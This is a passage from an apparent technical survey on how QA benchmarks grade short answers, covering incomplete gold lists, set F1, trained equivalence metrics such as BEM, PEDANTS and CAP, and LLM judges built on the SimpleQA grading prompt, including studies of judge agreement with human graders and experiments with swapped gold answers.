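Accepting coarser answers made little difference to models answering in the ordinary way. PaLM 2-L got 49.5% of the questions right at the finest level and another 5.6% only at a coarser one. It got the other 44.9% wrong at every level, largely because it gave specific answers even when it lacked the specific information. Yona and colleagues then drew several responses to each question and had a model reduce them to the most specific answer consistent with them all. Three responses that give different days in 1958 as someone's date of birth become "1958". With this method,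 the gap between accuracy at the finest level and accuracy at any level grew to nearly 20 points. Some of those coarse answers may be guesses, since a Russian-sounding name is enough to suggest that someone was born in Russia.

Newer models also tend to give more detail than they can get right. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) asked four recent models for the birth and death dates of famous people. Shortening Ministral 3 3B's answers to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%. Shortening a smaller model's answers to the century raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%, which shows that scoring on accuracy alone easily rewards vague answers.

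Their own score for dates treats an answer as narrowing down a span of 1,000 years:

credit = log(1,000 / width of the answer in years) / log(365,000)

A correct day scores 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18. No answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. The smaller model's century answers averaged only 0.03 on this scale. Other kinds of question, such as those about authors or founders, have no such natural scale. For these, Ellinger and Groh ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and preferred the more specific of two correct answers. Under this ranking, generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every tested model.

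Adding coarser answers also doesn't help when a response is more specific than the gold answer. If Wikidata records only a year of birth, a response with the correct full date counts as wrong.

### Questions that need a set of answers

In a list question, the entries in the gold set are separate facts, and a system should find them all. The usual scores compare the set of items in the response with the set in the gold list:

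- **Precision** is the share of the response's items that are on the gold list.
- **Recall** is the share of the gold list's items that are in the response.
- **F1** combines the two with the same formula as token F1, but counts whole items instead of words.

The question about South Africa's metropolitan municipalities has seven gold answers. Exact match gave full marks to a response that named one of them and no marks to a response that named all seven. Set F1 corrects this by giving the first response 0.25 and the second 1.

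However, set F1 penalizes responses more heavily when a gold answer is missing, because it counts every unlisted item as an error. South Africa has eight metropolitan municipalities, but a response that names them all earns only 0.93 against a gold list of seven. El Hamdani and colleagues use the question "Which teams has Lionel Messi played for?", whose gold list has Argentina, Inter Miami, Barcelona and Paris Saint-Germain. It leaves out Barcelona B, the reserve team he played for as a teenager.

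| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with Barcelona B on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four listed teams | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The four listed teams and Barcelona B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The four listed teams and Spain | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Three listed teams and Spain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Against the original list of accepted answers, the most complete response scores lower than a shorter one and the same as a response that puts Messi in the wrong national team. Adding Barcelona B to the list moves the most complete response ahead of the shorter one. The list still isn't finished, because someone has to decide whether Argentina's youth teams count.

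Gaps in a gold set can be large even when annotators have searched for every plausible answer, as they did for AmbigQA. *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) tested a system on AmbigQA, and the scoring counted 1,323 of its answers as wrong. A manual check of 25 of these found 13 that reworded a gold answer and seven that were correct but missing from the gold set. If the same shares hold for all 1,323, the system's precision was about 92% rather than the measured 61%, although a sample of 25 leaves a wide margin of error.

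Gaps in the gold set affect stricter scores even more. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 research tasks, most of which call for a complete list, and counts a response as fully correct only if it matches the gold list exactly. In January 2026 the best system had an F1 of 81.9% but was fully correct on only 66.1% of tasks. On another 10.3% it found everything on the list but added other answers. Gupta and colleagues describe this as hedging, but a gap in the gold list would produce the same result. To reduce that risk, three reviewers researched each task without seeing the gold answer, then settled any differences. Tasks also name a date or source, as in "According to the 2020 Census".

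A gold list taken from a named source can still be incomplete. *ListQA* (2026) takes each gold list from a single Wikipedia table, and acknowledges that a valid item missing from the table lowers a model's score. *CMASS* (2026), a set of search tasks, has stricter rules for when a list counts as complete. An auditor can rely on a document that gives the full list or its length, or can check every member of a fixed group, such as the fifty US states. Otherwise, the auditor has to record a search that finds no more items, though *CMASS* notes that this doesn't prove there are no others.

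### Additions from language models

Language models can propose missing answers much faster than people can, but people still have to check them. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, the researchers rated each pooled answer to 100 list questions by hand as a match, debatable or not a match, whether it came from the gold set or from a system. They removed debatable answers from both the gold set and the systems' answers before scoring, so these neither helped nor hurt a system. For seven questions, including one about Soviet crime films not made in Russia, they rejected every original gold answer and found no replacement.

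The paper estimates that a third or more of the errors in earlier results came from the gold answers, which is probably too high. The share of questions on which a search-based system found every gold answer rose from 35% in the earlier results to 55%, so failures fell by about 31%. But the researchers had also joined passages from the same Wikipedia page, which made the task easier. Even after pooling, a later system loses precision if it finds a correct answer that nobody had pooled.

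Some benchmark makers rely more on automatic checks. *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) had three large Japanese language models each write a million responses to every question, filtered them with rules and by frequency, and kept 1,000 per question. A frequency filter is unlikely to catch a mistake that the models make often. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) instead took its answer lists from Wikidata and had two annotators check that each list was correct and complete. Its makers then re-checked random samples of 50 questions per subject until a round had no errors. A sample of 50 questions with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

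Researchers who have replaced exact match with an LLM judge often still give the judge a list of aliases. *Return or Revise?* (2026) supplies the list and tells the judge to reject broader or narrower answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tells the judge that each listed answer "counts as a full answer", so a judge that follows the instructions will also accept a wrong alias. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) asks its judge whether each item in a response is equivalent to something on the gold list, so a correct item that is missing from the list still fails.

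## Trained metrics that judge answer equivalence

No gold set can include every rewording of an answer. Since 2022, several groups have instead trained small models to judge whether two answers are equivalent, using pairs that were already labeled. Such a model takes the gold answer, the response and usually the question as input, and outputs a score that is converted to "correct" or "wrong" using a cut-off. It takes little compute to run and always gives the same input the same mark.

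### BEM

Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of answers to SQuAD questions, using the four yes/no questions described earlier. To get training examples, they split SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five question-answering models, each answering the part it had not seen. For testing, they took answers from three other systems of varying strength. They left out answers that exactly matched a gold answer.

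Raters judged 55% of the remaining pairs equivalent. Two raters of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84.

The ratings show several faults in token F1. A sizeable share of answers were equivalent at every F1 level above zero, and the cut-off that best separated equivalent answers from the rest was only 0.2, so a score of 0.6 does not mean an answer is twice as good as one scoring 0.3. Wrong answers can also score highly. One question asks how two classes of computing problem are believed to be related, and the gold answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". A system answered "P is not equal to NP", a different claim that shares five of its six tokens with the gold answer and so gets an F1 of 0.83. Equivalent answers can score 0, as "0.5–1.4 m" does against "50–140 cm". Token F1 also ignores the question and depends heavily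 on the number of gold answers. When Bulian and colleagues kept only one gold answer per question, each system's F1 fell by about 7.5 points.

BEM, short for "BERT matching", is a version of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model that Google released in 2018. Bulian and colleagues trained it on 9,090 rated pairs, which took less than five minutes on a specialised chip. Given a question, its gold answer and a candidate answer, BEM scores how likely the candidate is to be equivalent to the gold answer. On one system's answers, a version without the question agreed with raters 89.3% of the time, and adding the question raised this to 90.7%. Adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%, perhaps because few examples depend on the passage and most of its text is irrelevant.

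| Grader | Agreement with raters on the test pairs |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 70.3% |
| Token F1, cut-off 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Token F1, cut-off tuned on the training pairs | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% |

BERTScore compares BERT's numerical representations of the words in each text and is not trained on human verdicts. Exact match gets 54.7% accuracy by rejecting every pair. Tuning the threshold removes about half of BEM's lead over token F1, so part of the improvement comes from choosing a sensible threshold.

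In scoring whole systems, BEM came much closer to the human raters than exact match did. The raters scored the three systems at 83.3%, 96.7% and 96.8%. BEM scored them at 84.6%, 96.0% and 97.0%, and exact match at 71.6%, 88.6% and 89.8%. BEM also needed fewer gold answers, losing about 4 points when only one was available, compared with 7.5 for exact match.

### PEDANTS

BEM learns its standard from thousands of verdicts, and nobody can read off which rule it applied to a given answer. Li and colleagues wanted a metric that followed the seven quiz-derived rules and was small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Their classifier, PEDANTS, grades a response in four steps:

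1. It reads the question and gold answer and gives a probability to each of seven question types: who, why, how, what, when, where and which.
2. It reads the question, gold answer and response and gives a probability to each of the seven rules.
3. It calculates the token F1, precision and recall of the response.
4. It combines all these numbers with a weighted count of the words in the three texts, and returns "correct" or "wrong".

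Steps 1, 2 and 4 use logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts that into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Li and colleagues illustrate the design with two questions about Joe Biden.

| | Name question | Date question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is the president of the US in 2023? | When did Joe Biden become the president of the US? |
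| Gold answer | Joe Biden | Jan 20, 2021 |
| Response | Joseph Biden | 2021 |
| Precision | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| Recall | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Question type | who | when |
| Rule | 1 (aliases) | 2 (numbers) |
| Verdict | correct | wrong |

For the name, each text has two tokens and they share one, so F1 is 0.50. For the date, the response's only token is one of the three in the gold answer, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 1/3 divided by 4/3, which is also 0.50. (Li and colleagues swap the precision and recall for the date, which does not change F1.) No cut-off on token F1 can therefore accept one response and reject the other. In PEDANTS, F1 adds the same amount to z in both cases, so the other inputs must distinguish the two responses. If "when" and rule 2 lower the total, a date needs more overlap than a name to pass.

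The training data are Bulian and colleagues' 9,090 pairs and 3,989 more that GPT-4 generated from a few examples of each rule. GPT-4's judgments about numbers were unreliable, and it often treated "2008–2010" and "2010" as equivalent. Li and colleagues checked 300 of its examples by hand, mostly about numbers, and changed the label on 180.

The test set for PEDANTS contains 42,090 answers that matched no gold answer exactly. Six language models wrote them for six benchmarks, three with short answers (including NQ-Open) and three with longer ones. Paid annotators judged the answers using the seven rules. Two annotators judged each of 6,626 answers and disagreed on 12.1% of them, giving a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. They agreed less often than Bulian and colleagues' raters, who judged only short spans and could see the passage.

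The agreement of exact match, token F1 and BERTScore with human judgments ranged from about 25% to 90% depending on the benchmark. Agreement varied much less for PEDANTS, GPT-4 and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT that Li and colleagues trained on the BEM ratings as a stand-in for BEM. PEDANTS did better than RoBERTa on short answers and worse on long ones. GPT-4 was the most reliable overall, but far slower and more expensive.

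| Grader | Time for 10,000 answers | Disk space | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or token F1 | 3 seconds | none | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | 5 MB | none |
| RoBERTa (needs a graphics card) | 5 minutes | 499 MB | none |
| GPT-4 | 140 minutes | not applicable | $120 |

PEDANTS also ranked the models in the same order as people did on four of the six benchmarks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each benchmark had only three models.

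The weaknesses of PEDANTS come from its small size. Its vocabulary is limited to the words in its training data, so it can't match "chilly" with "cold". Its judgments matched people's on about 90% of the answers it assigned to the alias rule but only 75% of those it assigned to the number rule. Most of the number errors that Li and colleagues examined came from date formats, such as "Feb, 2018" and "02/2018". PEDANTS never assigned an answer to rule 7, which accepts correct answers missing from the gold set. The likelier explanation is that a classifier with no knowledge of the world can't recognise such answers, although Li and colleagues take the result as a sign that the rule is of little use.

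### CAP

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* introduces CAP, a metric that compares statements instead of answers. A small language model first combines the question with each answer, turning "When did the US hockey team win the Olympics?" and "1980" into "The US hockey team won the Olympics in 1980." A second model then performs natural language inference, estimating the probabilities that one statement entails another (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

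CAP runs this test in both directions. For a statement a and a statement b, the score in one direction is:

D(a → b) = P(entailment) + 0.30 × P(neutral)

The final score combines the two directions:

CAP = 0.85 × D(gold → response) + 0.15 × D(response → gold)

Both weights came from trying five settings on 1,000 held-out examples. The table shows the calculation for the hockey question with the gold answer "February 1980", assuming that the inference model is certain of each verdict.

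| Response | D(gold → response) | D(response → gold) | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 1980 | 1.00 (entailed) | 1.00 (entailed) | 1.00 |
| 1980 | 1.00 (entailed) | 0.30 (neutral) | 0.90 |
| 24 February 1980 | 0.30 (neutral) | 1.00 (entailed) | 0.41 |
| 1984 | 0.00 (contradicted) | 0.00 (contradicted) | 0.00 |

The response missing the month scores more than twice as high as the correct response that adds the day. This nearly reverses Bulian and colleagues' definition, which accepts extra relevant detail and penalises omissions. In the tests, partial answers also averaged higher (0.84) than correct answers with true additions (0.50), although the paper's own ranking puts the true additions higher. CAP ordered such pairs correctly only 16% of the time.

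The gold → response direction is weighted heavily because only that direction can catch a false claim added to a correct answer. Such a response still entails the gold answer, so testing response → gold alone would give it full marks. But the gold answer seldom entails true additions either, so the model needs outside knowledge to tell true additions from false ones.

The main test measured how often a metric gave the better of two answers the higher score across 7,827 examples, where guessing would be right half the time. CAP scored 77.7%. The best of the five baselines was COMET, a metric trained to evaluate machine translation, at 61.1%, and BERTScore scored 56.2%. The comparison did not include BEM, PEDANTS or an LLM judge, so it does not show that CAP is better than the metrics most like it.

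The test data also differ from ordinary factual benchmarks. The questions come from three multiple-choice exam sets. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was asked to write a response for each class, such as "partial" or "contradictory", and the requested class became the label. One person relabelled each of 1,638 examples, and the kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.779. This is good agreement, but responses written to fit a class are probably easier to classify than real ones.

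Among GPT-4o's human-labelled answers, wrong answers scored 0.26 on average, different but correct answers scored 0.32, and correct answers with true additions scored 0.40. The two correct classes made up about 45% of the answers, and a cut-off low enough to accept most of them would also accept many wrong ones.

### What a validation on one dataset allows

Researchers often cite BEM's agreement of nearly 90% when they use it on other benchmarks. Later checks found anything from 58% to 96%.

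| Test set | Who or what produced the answers | BEM's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic VQA | people in a user study | 96% |
| SQuAD, no exact matches | three systems that copy spans | 90% |
| NQ-Open, 300 answers, no exact matches | a system that copies spans | 87% |
| DIVER-QA | large language models | 82% |
| ROPES | Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model | 58% |

The best result comes from *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023), a set of questions about pictures, where BEM was stricter than a human judge in 3% of cases and more lenient in 1%.

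BEM's worst result comes from *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), an early version of PEDANTS, which used 1,688 questions about cause and effect, such as whether there will be more or less blue ice at a glacier than at a frozen lake. BEM disagreed with the annotators on 702 answers, mostly because it accepted "less" for "more" or "Thursday" for "Wednesday". Such words appear in similar sentences, so models like BERT represent them similarly, and SQuAD probably contained too few such contrasts for BEM to learn the difference. On the same questions, exact match disagreed with the annotators on only 102 answers, and token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 on 51.

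To test metrics on a different style of answer, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) built DIVER-QA in *Revisiting NLI*. They collected 3,000 answers that recent language models had written, often in full sentences, and people compared them with the gold answers. BEM agreed with people on 82.3% of the answers, but the results imply that a grader that accepted everything would have scored about 73%. GPT-4o agreed with people on 83.6%, as did a ready-made inference model that tested only whether the response entails the gold answer. Adding a check for the gold answer's exact words raised the inference model to 84.5%. The differences between these three are too small to rank them. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 89.9%, which does not match its main results.

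Agreement can also hide errors that favour one system. In the *CFMatch* experiments, Li and colleagues scored three models on NQ-Open with several graders. They trained one copy of BERT on the BEM ratings and another on the same ratings plus examples of the quiz rules.

| Grader | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.4% | 4.4% | 10.8% |
| BERT, BEM ratings only | 80.2% | 82.8% | 23.1% |
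| BERT, with quiz-rule examples | 75.9% | 69.4% | 28.5% |
| Logistic regression, with quiz-rule examples | 68.9% | 51.6% | 28.8% |

The study has no human score to compare with these, because two annotators marked only 250 answers by hand, spread over three models and three benchmarks. Still, the 82.8% score for Llama 2 7B is hard to believe. In Badshah and Sajjad's study, people accepted only 65% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to NQ-Open questions and 46% of those from Mistral 7B, a newer model of the same size as Llama 2 7B. BERT probably accepted many wrong answers from Llama 2 because they were long and BERT had been trained on short spans.

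A validation therefore supports using a metric on similar questions, with answers of similar length from similar systems. It gives little evidence about a new style of answer, and it needs repeating when the systems change. A metric can also agree well with human scores for whole systems and still misjudge single answers, because its errors can cancel out across many answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about local knowledge, one LLM judge's scores correlated above 0.95 with human scores for whole systems in most conditions. For single answers, the correlations of such metrics were only about 0.6 to 0.8.

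Training on more varied data helps. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to check a response against a gold answer. The 43,204 training examples came from 15 models and 17 benchmarks, and GPT-4o supplied most of the labels. They tested the trained models on seven new benchmarks, with answers from 19 models, four of them new, and people checked every test label. All 14 models agreed with the labels more than 95% of the time, and one with 3 billion parameters did better than GPT-4o. This is a much stronger test of transfer than BEM's original one. However, these figures also cover mathematics, multiple-choice and classification questions, where the right answer is usually easier to recognise than in open-domain question answering.

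### Why researchers still want a small, fixed metric

Although large language models grade well, a weaker classifier can be useful when a task needs a huge number of verdicts. If a team trains three versions of a system, each for three passes over 10,000 questions, grading every answer takes 90,000 verdicts. At the speeds and prices Li and colleagues measured in 2024, GPT-4 would take 21 hours and cost about $1,080, while PEDANTS would take nine minutes.

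Fixed metrics also make results easier to repeat. A company can update or withdraw a model that it sells access to, and scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. Two teams can use the same downloaded classifier years apart. This is also true of a large language model with downloadable weights, so the main argument for the smaller metric over such a model is that it needs less computing power.

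A fixed metric's faults don't change, however, and they matter most when a team uses the metric in training. If it accepts long answers too easily, a system trained to raise its score may learn to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Before relying on the metric, a team can have people mark a few hundred of its own system's answers, as Bulian and colleagues did for NQ-Open, and repeat the check when the style of the answers changes.

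## Language models as graders of short answers

A large language model can grade answers without any of the training that BEM or PEDANTS needed. The evaluator gives this LLM judge plain-English instructions, the question, the gold answer and the response, and asks for a verdict. Kamalloo and colleagues' 2023 prompt for NQ-Open did little more than ask whether the response was correct. Later prompts are much longer, and the one researchers copy most often comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

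### The SimpleQA prompt

In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the company describes its grader as a ChatGPT model that returns one of three grades:

- **Correct:** the response fully contains the gold answer and does not contradict it.
- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the gold answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- **Not attempted:** the response does not fully give the gold answer, but does not contradict it either.

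The third grade, "not attempted", separates refusals from wrong answers, which affects the benchmark's main score. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, its F1 on SimpleQA is 2C / (N + A). On the 2025 version, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, for an F1 of 28.3%. If the judge had marked another 10% of all responses "incorrect" instead of "not attempted", the F1 would have been 26.4%.

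Most of the prompt is worked examples. The main ones are about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the gold answer is "Malia and Sasha".

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| sasha and malia obama | correct |
| Malia and Sasha, with a remark that the model is not sure | correct |
| Both daughters' full names, with their dates of birth | correct |
| Malia | incorrect |
| Malia, Sasha, and Susan | incorrect |
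| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | incorrect |
| Three children, names unknown | incorrect |
| I don't know | not attempted |
| Two children, one of them Malia, the other name uncertain | not attempted |

The bare answer "Malia" fits OpenAI's definition of "not attempted", since it leaves out a name and contradicts nothing. But the grading prompt marks it incorrect, presumably because it implies that Obama has only one child.

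Further rules cover numbers, omissions and spelling. A number must be right to the last significant figure of the gold answer, so "115k" and "124k" pass against "120k" but "113k" fails. A response may omit anything the question makes clear, such as "California" after "San Francisco". If the gold answer contains more than the question asked for, the response needs only the part that answers the question. Misspelt names pass if they clearly refer to the same person. "Michelle" is enough for the name of Obama's wife, which is more lenient than NAQT's rule that a given name alone is not enough.

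The prompt isn't fully consistent. One example accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m, to show that the unit can be omitted, although 1.75 fails the rule on significant figures. The prompt is also unclear about extra information. Under one rule, a response fails only if it contradicts the gold answer, while another allows hedging only if the response contains "no incorrect information". A response that named both daughters but gave a wrong date of birth would pass under the first rule but might fail under the second.

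### Ten gradings of the same response

Such gaps matter only if they change verdicts. To find where they did, Haas and colleagues collected several models' answers to their revised benchmark, SimpleQA Verified, and had the judge grade each answer ten times at a temperature of 2.0, a very high setting for the randomness in a model's choice of words. They read the responses on which the ten verdicts differed most and found four recurring patterns.

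| Pattern | Question | Gold answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but adds information or corrects the question | Who was governor of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949? | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, who served until May 1950 |
| Approximately right number | How many stars could Annie Jump Cannon classify per hour by 1913? | 200 | three a minute, or 180 an hour |
| Claims that the information does not exist or is hard to find | What is the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988? | Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo | no such player found in the major databases |
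| Soft refusal | How many years did Burt work in his department in the series *Severance*? | 7 | a very long time, but the show gives no exact number |

The judge had trouble determining whether the first two kinds of response were correct and whether the last two were attempts. The rule on significant figures probably caused some of the trouble with numbers. A gold answer of "200" could have one significant figure or three, and a response of 180 passes only in the first case, where it rounds to 200.

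Haas and colleagues made three main changes:

1. **Numbers.** The gold answer now includes an acceptable range. Counts up to 50 must be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and those above 10,000 by about 5%.
2. **Added material.** Only the part of the response that directly answers the question counts. Anything else is ignored unless it contradicts the gold answer.
3. **Hedging.** A response may mention several candidates if it finally settles on one, and the judge grades that one. If it never settles, the grade is "not attempted".

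The third change moves the list of three guesses about Obama's daughters from "incorrect" to "not attempted". A model still gets no credit for listing guesses, but it is penalized less. The revised prompt also has more examples of evasive replies, and is 1,124 words long, up from 963.

The new ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5% to 58.4%. Some are generous. For a question asking for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the gold answer is 2,111,578, but any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 now passes.

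Under the second change, the response with the wrong date of birth is marked correct, because a false addition counts against a response only if it contradicts the gold answer. The quiz-derived rules of Li and colleagues would reject the same response. The score therefore measures whether the model can give the correct answer, even if other parts of its reply are false.

Grading the same answer repeatedly reveals only unstable verdicts. It misses mistakes the judge makes every time, which researchers usually find by comparing the judge's verdicts with human graders' verdicts.

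### Agreement with people

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) compared 54 models with human annotators as graders of 1,994 responses. Four language models wrote the responses, answering questions from six datasets. SQuAD and HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page, supplied about a third of the sample. The other four datasets covered conversations, technical support and company documents. Three trained annotators compared each response with the gold answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each model did the same twice, with the texts in a different order, and the study averaged its two marks.

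A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human mark, and 36 of the 54 did. But a judge that always marked 0.3 lower than people would still correlate perfectly with them. Han and colleagues therefore also calculated each judge's kappa with the individual annotators and compared it with the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. They counted 27 judges as performing at least about as well as a typical annotator.

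| Grader | Average kappa with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 |
| Other annotators | 0.801 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.005 |

A more capable model doesn't necessarily match human judges better, since GPT-5 Chat scored below a model with 8 billion parameters. Mixtral 8x22B graded some of its own answers and may have benefited from favoring them, but Llama 3.1 8B also graded some of its own and did much worse.

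In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people graded a random sample of 100 responses to questions about long chat histories. Kappa was 0.790 between the two people, and 0.805 and 0.747 between each of them and the automatic grader, so the grader agreed with each person about as much as they agreed with each other.

On the statute questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge agreed with people less closely than people agreed with each other. Two of the paper's authors graded GPT-4o's answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The judge matched the human verdicts on 88.3% of answers, but the published counts imply a kappa of only about 0.74. Of all the answers, the judge rejected 10.8% that people accepted and accepted 0.9% that they rejected, which lowered GPT-4o's measured accuracy from 72.0% to 62.1%. Many of the rejected answers were true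 but less detailed than the gold answer.

Other studies have no human baseline. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, graded short factual answers using an open model, Qwen3-30B, with a version of the SimpleQA prompt. The judge agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of 240 random replies (kappa 0.95). Because the second rater was a Claude model, the study cannot show how often two people would have agreed. On 60 replies where the judge and a string-matching program had disagreed, the judge matched the final labels 86.7% of the time and the program 10.0%.

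A judge can agree closely with people who see the gold answer and still reject many correct responses, because the people are also checking equivalence. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested correctness instead. Their two annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. They labelled 400 answers that five older systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had given to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The kappa between them was 0.74, and a third person settled the disagreements. Because some graders give partial credit, Feng and colleagues reported average credit:

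| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| BEM | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| PEDANTS | 31.8% | 16.4% |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |

The LLM judges were far less likely than BEM and PEDANTS to accept wrong answers, but they denied correct answers 16% to 20% of the credit they deserved, mostly where the gold set was incomplete. The sample probably contains more awkward cases than a whole benchmark. In Feng and colleagues' pilot study, exact match rejected only 42% of the correct answers.

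### Swapping the gold answer

A judge also has its own knowledge of the subject, which may conflict with the gold answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts on purpose, in these steps:

1. They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA (questions about people and things of varying fame) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA.
2. They replaced each gold answer with a wrong one. In a random swap, this was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake.
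3. They kept only swaps that conflicted with what the judges themselves took to be the answer.
4. GPT-4o wrote two responses to each question in full sentences, one giving the original answer and one giving the swapped answer.
5. Each of thirteen judges graded both responses against both gold answers, using the SimpleQA prompt.

For example, one question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup. The original answer is Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap is "Joyce John II", who is not a footballer, and the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The judge is told to compare the response with the gold answer, so when the gold answer is Joyce John II, it should pass a response with that name and fail one naming Buffon.

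This gives four pairings. The table shows how often three of the judges gave the right verdict on SciQ with random swaps.

| Gold answer | Response | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | correct | 96.3% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Original | Swapped | incorrect | 97.6% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Swapped | Original | incorrect | 85.5% | 23.1% | 91.8% |
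| Swapped | Swapped | correct | 14.0% | 47.1% | 98.8% |

When the gold answer was false and the response matched it, GPT-4o accepted the response only 14% of the time. A judge can thus wrongly reject a response that gives the same name as the gold answer.

Lee and colleagues average the two pairings that share a gold answer, and define the gap as:

gap = accuracy with original gold answers − accuracy with swapped gold answers

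A judge that follows the gold answer has a gap near zero. When the gold answers are swapped, a judge that rejects everything scores 50%, and one that ignores them and grades from its own correct knowledge scores 0%. GPT-4o's 49.8% on SciQ is about what it would get by rejecting every response. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 35.1%, so it often accepted the true answer against its instructions.

| Judge (random swaps) | SciQ, original | SciQ, swapped | SciQ gap | NQ-Open gap | PopQA gap | FreshQA gap |
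|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 33.4 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 24.2 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 37.3 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 27.2 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 28.9 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

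(GPT-4o's figures for the separate pairings average to 97.0% with original gold answers, not 98.5%, but this hardly affects the gap.)

Plausible swaps had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's gap fell to 22.0 points on SciQ and 13.0 on NQ-Open, and GPT-5's never exceeded 1.3. These figures probably apply better to ordinary benchmarks, whose faulty gold answers are more often nearly right than absurd.

Lee and colleagues ran a control to check whether the judges were simply bad at following instructions. They asked each judge the questions directly and, where its answer differed from the gold answer, replaced the gold answer with the judge's. On NQ-Open, the gap nearly vanished, so the judges could apply a replaced gold answer when it matched their own. The control also suggests that they do not reject every gold answer they would not have given. If they did, they would have done worse with the original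 gold answers in this test, and the gap would have been clearly negative.

The gaps seem to depend on how strong the judge's knowledge is. They were larger when the swapped-in name was famous, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was obscure. They were smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to be less certain.

Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only a little. An explicit instruction to ignore outside knowledge cut its gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason before the verdict raised that gap to 66.2 points but reduced the gap for plausible swaps. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the response matched the gold answer, "Bing Russell", but rejected it because Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Shere Khan.

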